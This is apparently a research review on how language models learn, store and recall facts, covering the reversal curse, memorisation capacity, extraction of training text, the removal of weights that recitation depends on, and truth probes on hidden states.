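The companion paper also tested whether models could name a person given all six attributes. Accuracy was close to zero, no matter how varied the biographies were, unless the training text put some attributes before the name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found and named the same failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A".

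The experimenters fine-tuned pretrained models, including the largest GPT-3 (175 billion weights), on facts about invented celebrities. One set of 30 facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A second set of 30 put the description first. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact in the first two sets appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order of name and description. The test questions used new wordings.

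| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is partly an artefact, because answers had to match exactly and a description is harder to reproduce than a name. The zeros are harder to explain this way. Berglund and colleagues also found that, on a reversed question, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. This looks like what Calderon and colleagues call an empty shelf, because a fact that was stored but could not be recalled (a lost key) should have left some trace in the probabilities.

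The evidence is weaker for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal facts about private individuals, which could explain some of the gap, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the parent first and how often it mentioned the child first.

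Models easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the failure is not one of logic. It comes from the training loss, which measures only how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the loss on "A is B" therefore includes the probability of B given A but not the probability of A given B. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, but nothing in the loss makes a model's separate predictions obey it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training changes the model's representation of A to include information about B but does not change its representation of B.

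Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Apart from the relation's contribution, the model's score for the answer "Bob" to a question about Alice depends on one entry of a weight matrix, $W_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$. The reverse question depends on a different entry, $W_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$. After training on "Alice's husband is Bob" and similar facts, the second entry equals the entries that link Bob to every other wife, so the model does not favor Alice over them. Berglund and colleagues saw the same lack of preference in GPT-3.

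### Attempts to lift the curse

Allen-Zhu and Li called the reversal failure a fundamental limitation of models that write from left to right. The second half of the proof by Ma and colleagues counts against this. It shows that if the training data also contain empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", gradient descent settles on a matrix in which the correct reverse entry is larger than the competing entries, even though no training sentence gives a reversed fact. The proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, so part of the result is assumed. But the method also partly worked on a real model with a billion weights, raising its accuracy on reversed questions from nearly zero to about 50%.

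Most other remedies change what the model has to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models given standard training with the same amount of computing. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On a reversed task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and fine-tuning Llama with a similar objective raised its score by about 70 points.

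It would be natural to think that such a model now holds one fact that it can read in either direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, doubt it. They trained models to restore hidden words, which brought accuracy on Berglund and colleagues' reversed celebrity questions to 86.4% for BERT-large and 45.0% for Gemma 3. When they never hid the name the model would later have to give, accuracy fell to 0%. Inside the models, the hidden states for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma a simple classifier could not tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored the fact twice. (The classifier could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link might exist.)

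Reading in both directions doesn't solve the problem by itself either. BERT-style models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies mostly failed even on ordinary questions, because they learned to predict one word of a company's name from the other word instead of from the person. In October 2026, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reported that diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order, still fail at reversals, though the asymmetry is weaker. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) also treats the reversal curse as unsolved, and proposes using a second model to supply training on the reversed facts.

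### The order in which a model learns

These experiments compare models at the end of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million weights while it learned a similar set of invented biographies. They tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen used for that person, so it could not rely on memorised sentences. The model learned in three stages.

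The model first learned which answers were common. By the end of this short stage, its loss matched the best achievable using only statistics about the whole group. With 300 equally common universities, for instance, that loss would be $-\log(1/300)$, or about 5.7. The loss then stayed flat for a long period, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people, before the model began to learn who had studied where.

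The model was still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different times and imposed them on a new model as it trained. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau. They argue that attention heads first have to learn to attend to the person's name. Until then, the errors in predicting a university barely reach the part of the computation that handles the name, so the MLPs there can't learn to associate the name with the university.

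When some people appeared in the training data much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then took longer to learn about the rarest people. The model knew the most by the end of training when it trained first on a small group of people and then on everyone.

As soon as the model began to learn individual facts, it also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data. On average, it was less confident in these answers than in its answers about people who were in the data.

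When the model was fine-tuned on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the loss occurred in the MLPs. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also interprets the errors that follow such fine-tuning as forgotten facts.

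### Recognising a fact before producing it

A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France before it can produce "Paris" when asked. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this difference, called the generation-verification gap, in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of the cure for an imaginary disease (Hoibalbali), and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on the paraphrases alone, then asked the models either to supply the answer or to judge a proposed one.

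All the models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. After training on a changed fact, models produced the new answer instead of the old one but still judged both correct. The new text did not state that the old answer was wrong, and real-world updates seldom do.

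Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The web covers some of these much more than others. The models could neither produce the answers nor judge whether a given answer was right for older or less covered events. They could judge answers but not reliably produce them for better covered events, and they could do both for the best covered. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

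Guessing could explain much of that gap. Someone who knew half of the scores would produce 50% and, by tossing a coin for the rest, judge 75% correctly. GPT 5.4 averaged 84%, so only about nine points suggest knowledge that it could recognise but not produce. The figure also depends on how plausible the wrong scores were. The experiments with invented facts are better evidence, because some models judged those facts well above chance while producing almost none of them.

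More reasoning effort did not noticeably raise the share of correct answers produced. This seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that thinking helps recall, but a basketball score may have few related facts that could help a model recall it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Developers who fine-tune a model on new facts usually want it to reason with them. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested whether models can do this with obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models knew at most about 6% of these facts beforehand. One fact is that the protein IGFBP3 occurs in the embryo, and another is that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A model fine-tuned on both should be able to say which drug targets a protein found in the embryo.

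Six models with 1 to 8 billion weights recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered 5% to 18% of the chained questions. They did much better, at 77% to 98%, when a question asked what two facts had in common, because the answer was then also the answer to a question about either fact alone.

To see whether the missing knowledge was somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues used a test that they call self-patching. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run:

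1. Give the fine-tuned model a chained question and record the hidden states at the first subject ("embryo") at one layer.
2. Run the same question again, and at a different layer overwrite the states at that subject with the recorded ones.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether the answer is now correct.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Both runs use the same question, so the procedure adds no new information and only moves what the model has already computed to another depth. With the most effective layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the original accuracy. States from both early and late layers helped, especially when moved to the middle layers.

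Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning often stores a fact at a depth where the layers that combine facts can't use it. Once the model can recite the fact, the loss is close to zero, so training no longer changes where the fact is stored. They therefore added a term to the loss that makes the middle layer's state for the subject more like that of a later layer. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models.

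Patching can also help by accident, simply by disturbing the computation. For three Qwen models, Dai and colleagues compared it with patching from an unrelated fact and with asking the model to write out its steps:

| Weights | No help | Unrelated patch | Written steps | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 15.0% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion | 11.4% | 18.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
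| 7 billion | 12.4% | 19.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |

Self-patching clearly does more than disturb the model, but it is not a practical method because finding the best layers requires knowing the answers. Even at best, about half of the questions remained wrong, so misplaced facts can't explain every failure. The benefit of written steps grows from about 5 points in the smallest model to 27 in the largest, which suggests that the failure matters less in large models that write out their steps.

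Part of the gap may come from narrow training text, since Dai and colleagues taught each fact as a question with its answer. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, varied the text. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grade required the right conclusion, while a lenient one also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. When training repeated a fact in two fixed formats, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one. With 24 varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Repeating the same formats more often did not help.

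Training on varied examples also helped models remember older facts. After learning twenty facts one at a time, a model answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones correctly if it had been trained on varied examples, and 1% if it had been trained by repetition. Surprisingly, forgetting depended on how the later facts were taught, not on how the forgotten fact had been taught. Some trace of a fact could remain even when the model failed every question about it. For such facts taught by repetition, the statement typically kept 69% of its original rise in log-probability.

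### What carries over to frontier models

The effect of varied wording is the finding most likely to hold at larger scale. It appears in models trained from scratch on biographies and in already trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports that, as the number of invented facts grew, a model with 32 billion weights began to fail on reworded questions earlier than on direct ones. Obscure facts appear on the web in far fewer wordings than famous ones, so one would expect large models to store many rare facts that they can't readily recall, as Calderon and colleagues found. The celebrity experiment suggests that training on well-covered people reduces the problem.

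The reversal curse carries over in a much milder form. GPT-5's gap of nine points between direct and reversed questions is far smaller than GPT-3's drop from 96.7% to 0.1%. This is probably because real training text gives many facts in both orders, so the same weakness in learning would show up mainly where one order is rare. Berglund and colleagues cite supporting work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training texts influence a model's output. Texts with the names in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts with them reversed.

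The exact percentages probably don't carry over to real facts. The people in Allen-Zhu and Li's data have random attributes, while real facts are correlated. For example, someone who works in Menlo Park is more likely to have studied computing, and a model can use such correlations to store a fact or to guess it. Most of the other experiments add facts to an already trained model in short, clean sentences, which is not how a frontier model learns most of what it knows. Their results on forgetting and chained questions apply most directly to companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents.

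Developers of frontier models could settle much of this because they have the training text. They could find real facts that appear there in only one order or wording, then check whether their models fail when asked about those facts in a different order or wording.

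## How much models store and how much is copied text

Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on one biography of each person, could recite it and still fail most questions about that person. If large models stored most of their knowledge as copied text, the comparison with a parrot would be apt. How plausible this is depends partly on how much information the weights can hold and partly on how much training text a model can reproduce.

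### Counting facts in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits. In a 2024 follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li used this to count how much a model knew about each invented person. They had drawn Anya Forger's university from a list of 300, so naming it takes 8.2 bits. Her birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which makes 16 bits. With her birth city, field of study, employer and pronoun, the total is

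$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The employer's city adds nothing, because the employer determines it.

A model can get partial credit for a fact. If it gives the right university a probability of 0.5, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it gets 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. The count covers only names and attributes, not the words between them, because predicting a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance" doesn't require any facts about Anya.

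Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight at their peak, almost regardless of their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

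Those figures come from text that contained only biographies. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the models stored roughly a twentieth as much about people whose facts they saw 100 times. When they saw the facts 1,000 times, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. A lot of web text has little factual content, so this may be another reason models do worse on rare facts.

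Attention layers can store facts too, not just MLPs. With 1,000 repetitions, models without any MLPs still stored about 2 bits per remaining weight. With 100 repetitions, however, removing the MLPs reduced capacity per weight by a factor of more than 1.5.

### Why another estimate is nearly twice as high

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity through compression. With the help of a language model, a program can store a text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the text. Morris and colleagues count as memorised only the bits that a model saves compared with a reference model, which stands for how predictable the text is in general:

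$$\text{memorised bits}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}\right)$$

Researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helps a model predict another. As the number of strings grew, the total number of bits a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

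Morris and colleagues note that their estimate is higher than 2 bits but do not test why. Differences between the set-ups suggest some reasons. Every bit of a random string counts towards the total, whereas a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentence patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li do not count. The random-string models also trained for longer relative to their data. A model with 6.9 million weights has room for about 36,000 strings, and a training run would show it a set of that size more than 50,000 times. More repetition might have raised the biography figure too, although Allen-Zhu and Li doubt it. The need to store facts in a flexible form probably explains little of the gap, because models trained on one fixed wording of each biography stored slightly less.

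The constant also depends on the material. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels instead of random strings and got 0.78 bits per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the estimates work out as follows:

| Material | Bits per weight | Total | In gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, 1,000 repetitions | 2 | 14 billion bits | 1.75 |
| Invented facts, 100 repetitions | 1 | 7 billion bits | 0.9 |
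| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 3.15 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits | 0.7 |
| The weights themselves, at 16 bits each | 16 | 112 billion bits | 14 |

At 2 bits per weight, the model could hold 14 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 294 million people like Anya. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which together contain about 20 billion words. That comparison is rough, since it assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, and all these totals are extrapolated from much smaller models. Still, lack of room is unlikely to be the main reason a large model misses facts that are in Wikipedia.

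Language models don't have room to copy their training text wholesale. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, it has room for only 0.002 bits per training token. It can keep some passages word for word, but for most of its training text it can keep at best what many passages have in common. When they trained small models on real text, the models began to predict new text better only once the training set exceeded their capacity.

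The best evidence on how many real facts models can store comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which uses 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The answers are facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size ($R^2 = 0.91$). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning.

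Two features of the study weaken this result somewhat. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which removes ambiguous questions but also makes the link with size look more consistent. Li also treats accuracy as a measure of storage, but Calderon and colleagues found that a model can store a fact and fail to recall it.

The estimates in bits have a similar limitation. Models trained on a single wording of each biography stored almost as many bits per weight as models trained on varied wordings, so a model that can only recite its training sentences can store about as much as one that can use the facts in them.

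### Measuring whether a model can reproduce a text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised training text. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues described how to do this with a large language model, and their 2023 paper on measuring memorisation helped establish the usual test. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training passage (the prefix), has it generate the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the output exactly matches the original continuation.

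That test gives only a yes or a no. A more informative measure is the probability that the model produces the true continuation $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ after the prefix:

$$p(y \mid \text{prefix}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A tester can compute the probability of a continuation by feeding the model the whole passage once and multiplying together the probability it gave each true token, without having it generate any text. The product falls quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 96%, the whole continuation has a probability of 13%.

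Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1 produces the exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* in about 14% of attempts. The usual test checks only the single most probable output, so it misses this passage because that output differs slightly from the book. Counting two near-identical continuations as well raises the probability to 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, an open research model, the share of Wikipedia passages that count as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when small differences were allowed.

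### Comparing with text the model has never seen

A high probability may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Capable models will also repeat almost any sentence on request, including one written a minute ago. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose to settle the matter by running the same test on comparable text that cannot have been in the training data. For Wikipedia and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, their procedure went like this:

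1. Take 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the training data in December 2023.
2. Take 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, which the model has not seen.
3. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and compute the probability of the next 10 or 50.
4. Choose an acceptable rate of false positives and set the threshold from the controls. To allow 0.1%, for example, use the fifth-highest score among the 5,000 controls.
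5. Count a training passage as memorised only if its score is above the threshold.

The statistical guarantee comes from ranking a new passage's score among the control scores. If the passage were unseen and of the same kind as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would have a 5 in 5,001 chance of beating the fifth-highest control score. Predictability alone therefore can't easily explain a score above this threshold, which supports the claim that the model saw the passage, or a near-copy, and memorised it.

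The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at this threshold should produce about five false alarms. The guarantee also depends on how well the controls match, since later Wikipedia entries that were easier or harder to predict would make the threshold wrong. A passage below the threshold may still be stored in the weights in a form that this prefix does not bring out.

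The comparison matters most for short passages. On the usual yes-or-no test, OLMo 2 correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls for 10 tokens. About 24% of the apparent extractions would therefore be expected even if the model had never seen the text, though the comparison does not identify which ones. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single control that the model reproduced contained text from before the cutoff.

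Scoring by probability instead of yes or no reverses the order, so longer continuations show more memorisation. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the test found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with 50-token continuations and 1.06% with 10-token ones, after subtracting false positives. A long unseen passage almost never gets a high probability, so even a modest score is strong evidence of memorisation. Either way, the shares are small for a large model and a source as widely copied as Wikipedia.

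Cooper and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Morris and colleagues, who argue that generating a text does not prove memorisation, since a model can correctly complete a sum it has never seen. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a large dataset without duplicates reproduced training passages about as often as unseen ones. Cooper and colleagues object that the training data may have contained near-copies of the "unseen" passages, and that one test's failure to find memorisation is little evidence of what other tests would find. Both groups still subtract a baseline for how predictable the text is, one by comparing the model with another model and the other by comparing the text with other text.

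### How much of a book a model has memorised

Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They paired each of four books from the model's training data with a later book by the same author, published after the training cutoff. They scored every overlapping 50-token stretch of both books and set the threshold at the highest score any stretch of the later book reached, after removing quotations from older works. The later book paired with *The Hunger Games*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

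The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. These numbers look absurdly small, but over 50 tokens they correspond to an average probability of 29% to 38% per token, and no stretch of the authors' unseen prose did better. The table shows how much of each book lies in stretches that did:

| Book | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
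| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost none | almost none |

All four books were in the training data, so a book's presence there is not enough for a model to memorise it. How often each book is copied and quoted elsewhere on the web probably explains much of the difference, though the experiment did not measure this. Each result also rests on one control book and, unlike the Wikipedia results, has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

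Most of this memorised text would never appear in an output. Generating a continuation with a probability of $10^{-21}$ at least once, with 95% confidence, would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that a realistic number of attempts would produce. By that standard, the model can recite a substantial part of this very popular novel, but it has memorised much more of it than it would realistically output.

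### Reciting a sentence and knowing its fact

None of this measures whether Llama could answer a question about the plot of *The Da Vinci Code*. To recite a passage, a model must predict each token from the ones before it, and the prefix supplies the first cues. A question provides different cues, often just a name and a relation. But the answer may be only a word or two long, and the model could have learned it from sentences worded in many different ways without memorizing any of them verbatim.

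*FictionalQA* (2025) tested models on facts they had seen only in training documents, and found that they very often learned a fact without memorising word for word any document that contained it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with single biographies showed that a model can also recite a text without knowing the facts in it.

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, looked for a connection between memorisation and correct answers in finished models. They tested four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights on grammar, common sense and word prediction, and measured how well each model could reproduce the test items. Using these reproduction scores to predict which items a model got right was no more accurate than assuming it got every item right. Familiar wording did matter, though. When they replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually rarer in the training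 data, accuracy fell by 16% to 28% of its original value on three of the four tasks that need more than grammar.

A critic could fairly take this as evidence of a kind of shallowness that tests of copying would miss. But dictionary synonyms often make a sentence odd, and the study did not check how much people's accuracy would fall. The tasks also test language and common sense more than facts about named subjects.

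### Passages that a model guesses and passages that it recalls

A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorized it. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?* (2026), studied 64-token passages whose second half the Pythia models reproduced exactly when given the first half. One is code that draws a numbered series of lines, so anyone can continue it after seeing the first few. Another is a news text that occurs 783 times in the training data and whose second half can't be predicted from its first.

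Dentan and colleagues asked whether a model processes such passages differently. They trained small image-recognition networks on its attention weights, a grid of numbers showing how much each token draws on each earlier one. The networks had to sort passages into three groups: those the model did not reproduce, those it could guess because they follow a template or because the second half largely repeats the first, and all other reproduced passages, which they call recalled. On the hardest group to identify, the networks scored 89.0% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The score was 64.7% with an older scheme of four groups, based partly on how often a passage occurs in training.

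Guessed passages stood out in the lower layers, where tokens attend to earlier text that they repeat, while recalled passages stood out in the last layers, where each token draws on the few tokens just before it. This may explain why earlier studies located memorised text in different parts of the model. One study had pointed to a low-layer attention head, but over half of the passages it examined were code.

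Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, which accounts for some of the improvement. Some of the agreement follows from how the groups were defined, because repetition defines the guessed group and is easy to see in attention weights. Dentan and colleagues did not switch off any part of the model to check that reproduction depends on it. Their results fit an account by Huang and colleagues, in which a few tokens of the prefix trigger a few tokens of the passage and the model fills in the rest using its general language ability. If that account is right, even a recited paragraph isn't stored as one block that someone could find and delete.

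Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, found that memorisation was spread across layers in models fine-tuned for text classification. They mislabelled 15% of the training examples in 12 tasks, and a model can learn these wrong labels only by memorising them. They fine-tuned four small 12-layer models on this data, then replaced some of the layers with layers from models trained on the correct labels. Replacing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in most detail, undoing all of it required replacing seven to ten layers.

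Early layers mattered more on average, but the pattern varied with the task. Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models they had forced to memorise in two known layers. Swapping layers identified the right ones almost every time, while two less direct methods ranked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time. The experiment used arbitrary labels, so its results may not apply to passages or facts.

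### Removing the weights that recitation depends on

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) directly compared recitation with factual recall by removing parts of a model's weights and testing what it could still do.

Their method relies on curvature. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, that direction has high curvature. A memorised passage depends on precise weight values, so its own loss curves sharply in certain directions. But different passages depend on different directions, so in an average over a large amount of text each of these directions looks nearly flat. Directions that most text relies on keep a high average. Merullo and colleagues used this to remove weights without first having to say which passages they wanted the model to forget:

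1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP matrix $W$, record the vectors $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ at its output, which show how changes there would affect the loss.
2. Compute the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, and find their eigenvectors (their principal directions), $v_j$ and $u_i$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple parts, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$, where the average curvature of each part is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
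4. Keep the parts with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

They edited two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B. This is how much of its original accuracy the model kept:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
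| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still understand open-book questions and find the answers in the text provided, but it did worse on closed-book questions, so it had mainly lost the ability to supply facts from its weights. Recalling facts evidently depends more on weights that serve few purposes than reading does.

These figures don't establish that facts are much less fragile than recited text, and so must be stored differently, because a recitation has many more tokens to get wrong. The 16% is for historical quotations with an 8-token continuation. Suppose the edit made the model miss one token in five, whatever the task. It would then complete $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$ of the quotations and still get 80% of one-word answers right, which is close to what Merullo and colleagues found. Open-book and closed-book answers are about equally short,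 so comparing them doesn't have this problem.

The deleted parts are not a store of facts either, since arithmetic suffered at least as much as recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model gave the same correct working as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation needs narrowly specialised weights.

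Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. The ranking of relations by frequency is only approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the results suggest that the facts that depend on narrow, easily damaged weights are mostly rare ones.

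## Reading truth and facts from a model's internal states

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out whether a small model had tied a person's employer to the person's name or to the words before the employer. Probes can also test the claim that nobody can tell from a model's internal state whether an answer is true. Suppose a model reads "The city of Paris is in France" and then "The city of Paris is in Australia". If its hidden states differ in the same way for other pairs of true and false statements, someone with access to those states could flag a false statement without looking it up.

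### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. For each layer, they did the following:

1. Give the model each statement and record the hidden state at the final full stop, where attention heads can have gathered information from the whole sentence. In this model the state is a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers.
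2. Set aside 478 statements for testing and keep 1,116 for training.
3. Compute the average training state, $\mu$, and subtract it from every state.
4. Find the vector $w$ that brings the formula below as close as possible to 1 for true training statements and to 0 for false ones.
5. Apply the formula to the test statements.

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

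Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because moving a hidden state along it raises the estimated chance that the statement is true. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair backwards.

A probe with 4,096 adjustable numbers, trained on 1,116 examples, can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so only its score on new statements is informative. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false in new statements about cities almost perfectly.

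### What a successful probe shows

A high score on new data shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that later layers use it. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes.

There is also a risk that the probe, rather than the model, has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In their control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe that does well has presumably memorised which word goes with which label. They compare the two accuracies:

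$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

However, low selectivity does not prove that a probe is bad. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. The paper's proposed explanation is that hidden states may carry information about even a random labelling. For instance, a state that identifies the word gives a probe most of the information it needs to predict the label.

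Control tasks guard against memorisation, but a probe for truth can also go wrong because its labels coincide with another property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains that if two labels agree on every training example, the data can't determine which one the probe has learned. In simple sentences about cities, for example, the true statements are also the ones whose two names often occur together.

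### The first truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the hidden states a language model produced while reading simple statements about six topics, including cities and animals. The network could separate the true statements from the false ones. The paper's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, overstates this result, because a model that reads a false statement isn't lying.

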